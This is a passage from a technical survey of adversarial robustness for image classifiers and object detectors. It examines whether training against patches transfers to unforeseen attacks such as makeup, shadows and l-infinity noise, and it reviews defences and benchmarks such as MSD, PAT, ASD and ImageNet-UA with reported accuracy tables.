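If all three hold, a model's robustness to patches gives no assurance that it will withstand those changes. The argument does not rule out that a patch-trained model might withstand every shadow an attacker can cast.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a condition under which robustness is guaranteed to transfer. Let S(x) be the set of perturbed images used in training and U(x) the set available to the attacker, and let L_S and L_U be the worst loss within each set, averaged over images. If U(x) lies inside S(x) for every image, L_U cannot exceed L_S. If U(x) contains even one image outside S(x), the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 makeup designs for a face, and 999 of them lie inside the patch set and have a loss of at most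 0.2. If the last one lies outside the set and has a loss of 5, the attacker will choose it.

### An example with 100 pixels

Suppose an image is a row of 100 pixels, each with a value of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image a stop sign if the total is above zero. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so this image scores 0.1 whatever the individual weights are.

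A patch over five adjacent pixels can change each of them from 0.1 to −1, a drop of 1.1. If those five pixels carry all the weight, the score also drops by 1.1, to −1.0, and the label changes. If the weight is spread evenly, each pixel has a weight of 0.01, and the patch lowers the score by 5 × 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.055, to 0.045, so the label stays the same.

Now suppose the attacker darkens every pixel by 0.15, a faint change on this scale. Every pixel falls to −0.05, and so does the score of both classifiers. The two attacks exploit different properties of the weights:

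drop from the worst patch = 1.1 × the largest weight in any five adjacent pixels

drop from the shift = 0.15 × the total weight

Patch training reduces the weight in any one window of five pixels, but the total weight stays at 1, so the shift works as well as before.

No choice of weights could resist the shift here, because the image contains nothing else to rely on. Suppose the image also has one strong pixel, which is 1 on stop signs and −1 on other signs. A classifier that uses only this pixel withstands the shift, with a score of 0.85, but a patch over the pixel reverses its answer. Patch training would therefore discourage the classifier from using the pixel that protects it against the shift.

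A compromise is sometimes possible. With 7% of the weight on the strong pixel and the rest spread evenly, the score stays just above zero under the shift (0.013) and under a one-pixel patch (0.023). A patch that covers the strong pixel and four others lowers the score to −0.018, and no other share for the strong pixel, with the rest still spread evenly, keeps the score above zero under both this patch and the shift. The size of the attacks can therefore determine whether the two kinds of robustness conflict.

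Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, describe the same relationship for linear classifiers in general. They build on a proof that, under mild conditions, training on worst-case perturbations is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. If the attacker concentrates on a few features, the right penalty is on the largest weight, which evens the weights out. If the attacker can change every feature slightly, the right penalty is on the total size of the weights, which tends to set many of them to zero and concentrate the weight on the remaining features.

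In tests on spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files, Demontis and colleagues found that the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as attackers changed more words or keywords. Patches differ a little from these attacks because the altered pixels must be adjacent, and deep networks, unlike these classifiers, are not linear. The example shows how patch training could fail to help, but not how often it does.

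### Gaps in the search

The first premise overstates what adversarial training does, because training lowers the loss only on the altered images that its search finds. When Wu and colleagues trained DOA on faces, for instance, the search for the worst rectangle moved five pixels at a time and skipped the positions in between. These gaps are probably harmless, since neighbouring positions cover nearly the same pixels. Larger gaps can appear when the gradient doesn't show which way to search.

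In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using l-infinity, l1 and l2 noise together. An l1 attack limits the sum of all the changes, so it can alter a few pixels strongly, and an l2 attack limits their Euclidean length. The networks seemed robust to l1 and l2 attacks that followed the gradient, but accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers added gradient-free attacks.

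The networks had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. Most pixels in MNIST are completely black, so brightening one slightly has no effect and the gradient there is zero. Brightening it past the threshold does have an effect, but PGD relies on the gradient and so never brightens it that much.

A network trained only on l-infinity noise had the same flaw. Its loss against gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks was even lower than that of networks trained on those attacks, which seemed truly robust to them. A low training loss can therefore mean that the search failed to find a strong attack. Patches also change pixels by large amounts, so the search could miss a patch-trained network's weaknesses in a similar way.

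These gaps mean that even some patches inside the perturbation set may still fool the model, so they give no reason to expect patch training to transfer.

### Overlap between patches and natural features

The second premise depends on the size of the patches, since DOA's rectangle for faces is large enough to contain eye shadow. Combinations are harder to cover, because a rectangle that can contain either eye shadow or lipstick may be too small to contain both. Tramèr and Boneh measured a similar effect with l-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts of the image. One CIFAR-10 network was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one type of change for each image, and 56.0% accurate when the attacker could mix them, even though using more of one meant using less of the other.

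If developers enlarged the patches enough to reproduce every makeup design and shadow, some patches would hide so much of the object that the image would no longer have a correct answer. An l-infinity set large enough to include every shadow also contains images with no correct answer. Relighting changes the whole scene, so a patch set could include it only by letting patches cover too much of the object.

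### Robustness that nobody trained for

The third premise is true of the objective, but the training images, the network's design and the features it happens to learn can also make a model robust to other attacks. For example, DOA's training on rectangles also helped against masks of other shapes and, on road signs, against l-infinity noise.

The simplest test of transfer changes only the strength of the attack. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks on l-infinity noise with one limit and attacked them with noise at other limits. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with limits on a scale from 0 to 255.

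| Limit in training | No attack | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Hou and Liu stress that networks usually do best at the limit they trained on and generalise poorly to others. Even so, the network trained with a limit of 1 kept 51.01% accuracy at a limit of 4, where the ordinarily trained network had almost none. Its protection extended well beyond its perturbation set and weakened gradually.

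Results across different types of attack are less regular. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity noise, and it was 47.47% accurate against that noise. They then let the attacker choose between the noise and a second attack that the network had not been trained on. Adding a recolouring attack left accuracy at 47.47%, so recolouring did not fool the network on any image it had classified correctly under the noise. Adding a spatial attack, which moves pixels by small distances, lowered accuracy to 4.38%.

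Recolouring is a little like a change of lighting, so this result gives some hope that robustness can extend to natural features. However, the network was trained on faint noise, and one trained on patches may behave differently. The result also depends on the dataset. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, a network with the same design and training method went from 49.63% to only 34.27% when the researchers added the spatial attack.

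Training against one type of attack can also make a model worse against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested 32 attacks of five types on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. One type, elastic deformation, smoothly bends the image. Training on strong elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all four other types. Models trained on l2 noise were slightly less accurate against l-infinity attacks than models trained on l-infinity noise, but more accurate against everything else.

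Kang and colleagues tested each type of attack at many strengths, so they could separate these effects from differences in attack strength. They showed that an unbalanced choice of strengths can make some types look more dangerous than they are. A comparison between patches and shadows would need a similar range of strengths.

Some results also contradict what the 100-pixel example suggests. An l1 attack resembles a patch in that it can make large changes to a few pixels, although they need not be adjacent. Tramèr and Boneh found that a CIFAR-10 network trained only on l1 noise was 53.4% accurate against l-infinity noise of up to 4 levels, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network and 71.0% for one trained on that l-infinity noise. Training on concentrated changes therefore gave considerable protection against faint changes across the whole image. On MNIST, where the l-infinity limit was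 much larger, a network trained on l1 noise had 0.0% accuracy when the attacker could choose among all three types of noise.

Even small details of the training can change how much robustness transfers to other attacks. Wu and colleagues trained several road-sign models on rectangles of nearly equal area but different shape, and varied the number of PGD steps. The table shows the four models trained with the exhaustive position search and 30 or 50 steps. The square patches covered 5% of the image, about the same area as the training rectangles. The stickers followed Eykholt and colleagues and were optimised for 1,000 iterations.

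| Training rectangle and PGD steps | No attack | Square patch | Stickers on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 5 pixels, 30 steps | 94.00% | 91.46% | 82.5% |
| 10 by 5 pixels, 50 steps | 96.42% | 93.90% | 73.5% |
| 7 by 7 pixels, 30 steps | 92.27% | 89.02% | 90.5% |
| 7 by 7 pixels, 50 steps | 87.08% | 82.49% | 88.5% |

The model that did best against square patches did worst against stickers. The comparison is rough, because the sticker test used only 40 stop signs and differences in the patch results mostly follow differences in clean accuracy. Still, nobody could have picked the best model against stickers from the patch results. This is expected if the training objective does not enforce robustness beyond patches, and that robustness depends on what each network happens to learn.

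### Distinguishing the two kinds of failure

A patch-trained model may fail against a shadow because the shadow lies outside the perturbation set, so that even perfect patch training would not have covered it. It may also fail because the training itself failed, leaving the model weak against patches as well. Better patch training could fix the second problem but not necessarily the first.

Attacking a model with the kind of change it trained on can show whether its training failed or just did not transfer to other attacks. Wu and colleagues did this with their l-infinity-trained models. The road-sign model was 42.5% accurate against stickers but 86.76% accurate under a 20-step l-infinity attack with a limit of 8, so failed training does not explain its weakness against stickers.

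A test like this needs a strong search for attacks. One face model in the same experiments was trained on noise with limits of up to 8. Against noise with a limit of 16, its accuracy was 31.49% after 7 attack steps and 9.57% after 20. A researcher who used a weak search could conclude that training had succeeded and wrongly blame the threat model.

Li and colleagues trained a detector only on patches, but it never learned to withstand them. It could therefore have failed against clothing either because robustness to patches does not transfer or because the training did not produce that robustness.

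A more direct experiment would be to run the same shadow attack twice on a DOA model, first with shadows small enough to fit inside a training rectangle and then with larger ones. If a small shadow fools the model, the model is still vulnerable within the perturbation set it was trained on, even if PGD patch attacks did not reveal it. If the model withstands strong patch attacks and all the small shadows but fails against the large ones, the likely cause is that the large shadows lie outside that set.

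Large shadows are also stronger attacks, so the experiment needs a model trained on large shadows for comparison. If that model withstands them, the signs are still readable and a network of this design can learn to classify them correctly. If it fails too, the shadows may hide too much of the sign, or the search for adversarial shadows during its training may have been too weak.

### A proof that some kinds of robustness conflict

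Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no model can be robust to two types of attack at once. Each image in their proof has one strong feature, which usually equals the correct label (+1 or −1), and d faint ones. Each faint feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +η or −η, depending on the label, where η is a constant divided by the square root of d.

Suppose there are 10,000 faint features and η is 0.02. A single feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of all of them averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98% of the time.

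An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. An l-infinity attacker with a limit of 2η, here 0.04, can move the average of every faint feature from −0.02 to +0.02. Now compare two groups of attacked images:

- images with the label +1 whose strong feature the l1 attacker has flipped
- images with the label −1 whose faint features the l-infinity attacker has raised

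In both groups, the strong feature is usually −1 and the faint features average +0.02. The two groups have exactly the same statistics, so a classifier must output +1 equally often in both, even though their correct labels are opposite. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which a classifier can achieve by always giving the same answer.

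The theorem concerns l1 and l-infinity noise, but its proof requires only that an attacker can flip the strong feature, and a patch over that feature could do so. The l-infinity attacker raises all the faint features by the same amount, much like slightly brightening the whole image. On data like these, robustness to patches could therefore be incompatible with robustness to a change in brightness.

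Tramèr and Boneh also prove that robustness to l-infinity noise nearly conflicts with robustness to small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the faint ones. They caution that real data are far more complicated than their model. The conflict was much milder on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on both l1 and l-infinity noise was 61.1% accurate when the attacker could choose either, compared with at most 66.2% if it had matched specialised networks on both.

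### Limits on the loss under an unforeseen attack

Dai and colleagues ask the opposite question, which is when robustness to one set does provide some assurance about another. Their answer depends on how much an attack can move a network's internal features. If h(x) is the list of features that the network computes from an image, its variation over the attacker's set U is

V(h, U) = E [ max over x₁ and x₂ in U(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

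This is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over all images. Their theorem then gives

L_U − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, U),

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the classifier's output, and σ how fast that output can change with the features. The theorem assumes that U contains the whole of S. Both the worst image in S and the worst image in U then belong to U, so the distance between their features is at most the variation. Patches and shadows do not contain each other, but a researcher can let U be the two sets combined.

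If ρ and σ are both 1, the loss under patches is 0.5, and the variation over the combined set is 0.3, then the loss under the combined attack is at most 0.8. But a developer who trains only on patches does not know the variation over the combined set. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function, a rule that limits the variation over U whenever the variation over S is small. The rule must hold for every network of the kind in question.

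Such a rule does not always exist. Ordinary training uses a set that contains only the original image, so the variation over that set is always zero, however the network responds to an attack. Training on patches in one fixed corner also cannot provide such a rule for changes elsewhere, because a network that ignores the corner has zero variation under those patches, however sensitive it is to the rest of the image.

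When patches can appear anywhere, the 100-pixel example does have a limit of this kind. The pixels divide into 20 windows of five, so the total weight is at most 20 times the weight of the heaviest window. The shift can therefore lower the score by at most 0.15 × 20 / 1.1, or about 2.7, times as much as the worst patch does. This limit guarantees the right label only if the worst patch lowers the score by less than about 0.037, which would keep the shift's effect below the clean score of 0.1. Even with equal weights, the worst patch lowers the score by 0.055, so the limit is too weak to guarantee the right label.

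A deep network need not have such a limit. It could ignore every change confined to one region but respond when all regions change together. Patches that fit inside one region would then cause no variation, while a change in lighting could cause a great deal.

Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for certain linear feature extractors when the attacks are l-infinity noise or related attacks. They also measured 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that a linear function of the variation over a smaller noise set could bound the variation over a larger one. This suggests that a similar rule may hold for real networks under noise, but they did not test patches, makeup or shadows. They acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

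The theory still has some practical support. Adding a penalty on variation during l-infinity training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 4.38% to 18.62% when the attacker could also use the spatial attack, but lowered its clean accuracy from 82.83% to 72.91%.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed the assumption that one set contains the other. Their limit on the difference between the losses under two attacks is

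M · (d₁ + d₂) + D.

Here d₁ and d₂ are the largest distances that the two attacks, respectively, can move the network's output scores from their clean values, averaged over a sample of images. M limits how fast the loss changes with those scores, and D accounts for the limited sample size. The result requires a loss with a fixed maximum, which the usual training loss does not have.

This version can be used to compare patches directly with makeup or shadows. Patch training may reduce how far patches can move the scores, but the limit also includes how far the natural-feature attack can move them. If makeup can still move the scores a long way, the limit is too large to be useful, even if the model withstands patches well.

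## Training against a wider range of attacks

If patch training fails because attackers make changes outside the perturbation set, the obvious remedy is to enlarge the set. Developers can train on several types of attack, or on one broad set of changes limited by how different the altered image looks to people. They can also filter the model's inputs to remove changes that its training did not cover.

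### Several types of attack at once

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) compares three ways to train one classifier against l-infinity, l2 and l1 noise. In all three, the attacker may choose any one type of noise for each image, so the perturbation set is the union of the sets for each type.

MAX runs a separate PGD attack for each of the three attack types and trains on the result with the highest loss. AVG trains on all three results to lower their average loss, which can hide a weakness. A model with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 4.0 has the same average as a model with a loss of 1.4 on every type, but an attacker who can choose the type can cause a loss of 4.0 on the first model and only 1.4 on the second.

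Multi steepest descent (MSD) chooses a perturbation type at every step of a single attack. From the current image, it computes one candidate step per type, projects each candidate back into the set allowed for its type, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The search can therefore make l1 changes for a few steps and finish with an l-infinity change, which may lead it to images that three separate searches, one per type, miss.

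The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack failed on it.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity alone | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 alone | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
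| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with l-infinity training, MSD did less than three points worse against l-infinity noise and 37 points better against l1 noise. MSD also did best on MNIST, with 58.4% accuracy against all three types of noise, but there MAX (42.1%) beat AVG (34.9%). MAX and AVG were hard to tune on MNIST and often produced networks that stopped gradient-based attacks but not gradient-free ones, the same flaw that Tramèr and Boneh had found.

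MAX and AVG multiply the computation needed for the training attack by the number of attack types. MSD computes only one gradient per step, then runs each candidate through the network to measure its loss.

The main objection to all three methods is that someone has to list the attacks in advance. Maini and colleagues see no principled reason to expect protection against attacks outside the sets used in training. When they left l2 noise out of MSD training on MNIST, accuracy against an l2 PGD attack fell by only about two points. But l2 noise falls between changing a few pixels strongly and changing all of them faintly, so a shadow would be a harder test.

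A developer could add shadows or makeup to MAX or AVG, which only need an attack that produces an altered image. Adding them to MSD would be harder, because after a step of ordinary noise the image is no longer a shadowed version of the original, and the program would have to find the nearest image that is. Even with these additions, the union would contain only images altered in one way at a time, not images that combine makeup and shadow.

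In 2025, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues proposed instead to keep training an existing model on new attacks as they become known. The developer can then start with a shorter list of attacks, but still has to learn of each one before training the model on it.

### A set based on human perception

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the list with a single measure of how different two images look. Their measure, LPIPS, compares the internal features that a neural network computes from each image. At every position in a layer, these features form a list of numbers. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, adjusts for the size of the layer, and joins the results from several layers into one long list φ(x). The distance and the perturbation set are

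d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ and S(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }.

To check the distance against human judgement, the researchers showed people an original photograph and an altered one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 1,000 answers for each combination of seven attacks and three strengths. The average distance computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different".

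Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) then trains on the worst image within this distance. A simple projection isn't available here, so the search maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The second term is zero inside the set and adds a growing penalty outside it. During each search, λ rises from 1 to 10, so the limit constrains the attack loosely at first and more tightly later. On CIFAR-10, PAT took about a quarter as long as MAX or AVG training on four attacks.

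Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks not used in training. The table shows three of them, and its last column also includes the other two, l2 noise and an attack on JPEG-compressed images.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
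| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

This is good evidence that a well-chosen set can protect against unfamiliar attacks, including recolouring. The price is 16.5 points of clean accuracy.

PAT is much weaker against the strongest attack within its own training limit. One CIFAR-10 network trained with AlexNet distances of up to 1.0 was 27.8% accurate against four unfamiliar attacks combined, but only 9.8% accurate against the researchers' best perceptual attack, even though that attack was limited to a distance of 0.5. PAT trains with a faster, simplified version of this attack, which evidently misses many of the worst images. The unfamiliar attacks also didn't go far beyond the training limit, since their average distance from the original images was 1.13, only 13% above it.

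Visible makeup and shadows may be much further from the original image. Laidlaw and colleagues aimed to cover changes that people cannot see, and they exclude patches because patches can be visible, as ordinary shadows are. However, their limit applies to the computed distance, and some of the changes in their tests were easy to see. For example, 42% of people noticed the recolouring at the strength used in the table.

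LPIPS may also underestimate shadows. If darkening a surface shrank all of a network's features in proportion, scaling each list to length 1 would cancel the change, and only the edge of the shadow would add to the distance. In real networks the features don't shrink exactly in proportion, but some visible shadows could still fall within the limit. A researcher could easily check this by computing the distance between the road signs of Zhong and colleagues with and without a shadow, or between the portraits of Guetta and colleagues before and after they added makeup digitally.

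If the distances turn out to be too large, a developer could raise the limit. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 increased accuracy against the four unfamiliar attacks from 16.7% to 27.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 71.6%. A limit high enough for heavy makeup might also, like very large patch or l-infinity sets, admit changes that make one person look like another.

### Filtering out abnormal patterns

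Zhang and colleagues combine adversarial training with a filter called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which removes suspicious patterns before the image reaches the detector. ASD finds these patterns with a wavelet transform, which measures contrast separately at fine and coarse scales.

The transform divides a greyscale image into blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, it computes three details:

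½(b + d − a − c), ½(c + d − a − b) and ½(a + d − b − c).

The three details of a block measure its contrast from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. A chequered block with values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a diagonal detail of 0.8, while all three details of a uniform block are zero. The transform also computes half the sum of each block's four values, ½(a + b + c + d), and repeats the procedure on the results to find coarser patterns.

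ASD combines the three details into one number, averages it over neighbouring blocks and blurs the image wherever the result exceeds a threshold, which is 0.17 at the finest scale. The detector examines the original image and three versions filtered at increasingly coarse scales, and ASD merges the boxes the detector finds.

An attacker can try to avoid the filter with a low-contrast pattern. When Zhang and colleagues limited the range of pixel values in a patch to 0.17, the patch lowered the AP50 of an ordinary detector with ASD to 58.78. They therefore put the filter in front of an existing l-infinity-trained detector, which withstands faint changes better. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN under the strongest adaptive attack they tried.

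| Defence | AdvPatch | T-shirt patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| ASD alone | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| L-infinity training alone | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Both | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

The combination did better than either part alone against all four attacks, with almost no change in AP50 on clean images. Its scores are similar to or better than those of PBCAT, although neither part uses patches in training. It needs no new training, but the full version takes 56.8 milliseconds per image instead of 22.5. A version with a single filtered image takes 23.3 milliseconds and scores 78.91 against AdvPatch.

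The gain against camouflage depends on the detector. Adding ASD to l-infinity training raised AP50 against AdvCaT by about 15 points on Faster R-CNN and 13 on another detector, FCOS, but by less than two on YOLOv8. AdvCaT's camouflage colours limit its contrast and leave less for the filter to detect.

A stronger adaptive attack might also do more damage. The filter either blurs a region or leaves it alone, and a tiny change to a pixel rarely changes which it does, so the attacker learns little from the gradient about how to avoid the blur. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this with an attack that penalises large details, but a gradient-free search could find patterns that their attack missed. They did not test ASD against the unrestricted clothing pattern from the nine-defence study.

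Smooth natural changes pose a more basic problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that a change with small wavelet details must also be a small change to the pixels, which l-infinity training can handle. But they prove only the converse, that small pixel changes produce small details. Darkening a whole region evenly can change every pixel in it greatly without changing any detail inside the region.

A shadow reduces the details inside it, because multiplying all four pixels of a block by 0.43 also multiplies their contrast by 0.43. The shadow's edge is easier to detect, but it may still fall below the threshold of 0.17. If a shadow lowers a light surface from 200 to 86 out of 255, a block split by a vertical edge has a detail of about 0.45. The edge crosses only three of the nine blocks in each neighbourhood, so the average is about 0.15. Texture on the surface could raise the average above the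 threshold, but blurring the edge would still leave the sign dark. The l-infinity training would also be of limited help, because such a shadow lies far outside its perturbation set.

Blush and contouring also change colour gradually, so the filter would detect little of them. Lipstick and eyeliner have sharper edges, but so do bare lips and eyes. Zhang and colleagues designed ASD for object detectors and did not test it on makeup or shadows, so these are predictions based on how the filter works.

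### Detecting unfamiliar patches

*The Unseen Adversaries* addresses a narrower task, because its classifier detects patches but does not recover the correct label. The researchers also trained versions of the classifier without added noise, each on one of ten patches.

The version that did best on familiar patches was about 99% accurate on them. A different version did best on unfamiliar patches, averaging 79.9% and 76.9% accuracy on two collections of photographs. Random noise of the kind cameras produce lowered these figures by another five or six percentage points. Such noise is natural, but it isn't chosen to mislead the model, so this did not test the model against an attack that alters natural features.

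A classifier with 80% accuracy would be difficult to use in practice. If 10 of 1,000 images contained a patch and the classifier were equally accurate on clean and patched images, it would flag 8 of the 10 patched images and 198 clean ones. The test was also not adaptive, because it used ten patches optimised against other classifiers. Makeup and shadows are outside the task, since the classifier learns only to separate patched images from clean ones.

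### Testing on attacks left out of training

Each of these defences covers more than ordinary patch training, but a developer still needs to know how it performs against attacks they did not anticipate. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that developers are asked not to use in training: l1 noise, elastic deformation, changes to JPEG-compressed images, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. Fog and snow are the closest to natural-feature attacks. The attacker adjusts the shape of the fog, or the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, to mislead the model.

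The benchmark uses each attack A at six strengths and compares the model with specialists trained on that attack:

score(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the specialists' best six accuracies).

If a model's accuracies add up to 150 and the specialists' to 300, its score is 50. The final score is the average over the six unfamiliar attacks. An ordinary network scored 14.0, the best l-infinity-trained network 42.3 and the best l2-trained network 50.7. Stronger l-infinity training eventually lowered this average, and a developer who tested only on l-infinity noise would have chosen the wrong model. Raising the training limit from 4 to 32 levels reduced the average from 42.3 to 31.8 but increased the score against l-infinity noise from 72.1 to 88.1.

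*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, a later version of the benchmark, introduces eighteen new attacks and reports that a range of defences can improve robustness to attacks not used in training.

A defense's score against an attack can be biased if developers used that attack to choose their settings, even if they left it out of training. Zhang and colleagues picked ASD's threshold and number of scales by comparing results on AdvPatch, so ASD's score of 88.00 against AdvPatch may be slightly too high. The results on clothing are a fairer test in this respect.

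The attack also has to be adaptive, and one search method is rarely enough. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on l1 noise alone, and it was 69.1% accurate against an l1 PGD attack. When they added other l1 attacks, including gradient-free ones, its accuracy fell to 7.9%. Restarting attacks up to ten times lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across their models. A test for shadows could search much of the perturbation set directly.

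The strength of the attack also matters, because misreading a sign that people cannot read either is not a flaw in the model. Kang and colleagues stop increasing an attack's strength when the images start to confuse people, or earlier if accuracy drops below 25% even for a model trained against that attack. For a natural-feature attack, testers should ask people which sign or person they see. Asking whether they notice a change, as in the study behind PAT, would needlessly exclude ordinary shadows and makeup.

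Finally, researchers need to report results for each attack, because an attacker can choose the one that works best. The PAT network in the table averaged 46.4% accuracy over the five unfamiliar attacks, but only 32.5% when the attacker could choose among them for each image. The l2-trained network's accuracy fell further, from 31.5% to 12.3%.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports an even clearer example from a competition that gave teams images from ten attacks and tested their face recognisers on four, three of them new. The winning system blurred each image before recognising the face, and attacks on it succeeded 30.84% of the time overall. A gradient-based attack that tried to pass one person off as another succeeded only 6.10% of the time, but a simple grid of black lines stopped the system from recognising people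 71.09% of the time, and changing the most significant binary digits of the pixel values did so 81.75% of the time.

All of these were transfer attacks, so adaptive ones might have succeeded even more often. Tremoço and colleagues also tested one system that used adversarial training. It came last, with an overall attack success rate of 52.50%. This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because the system had an error rate of 39.24% on unaltered faces, compared with 4.11% for the winner.
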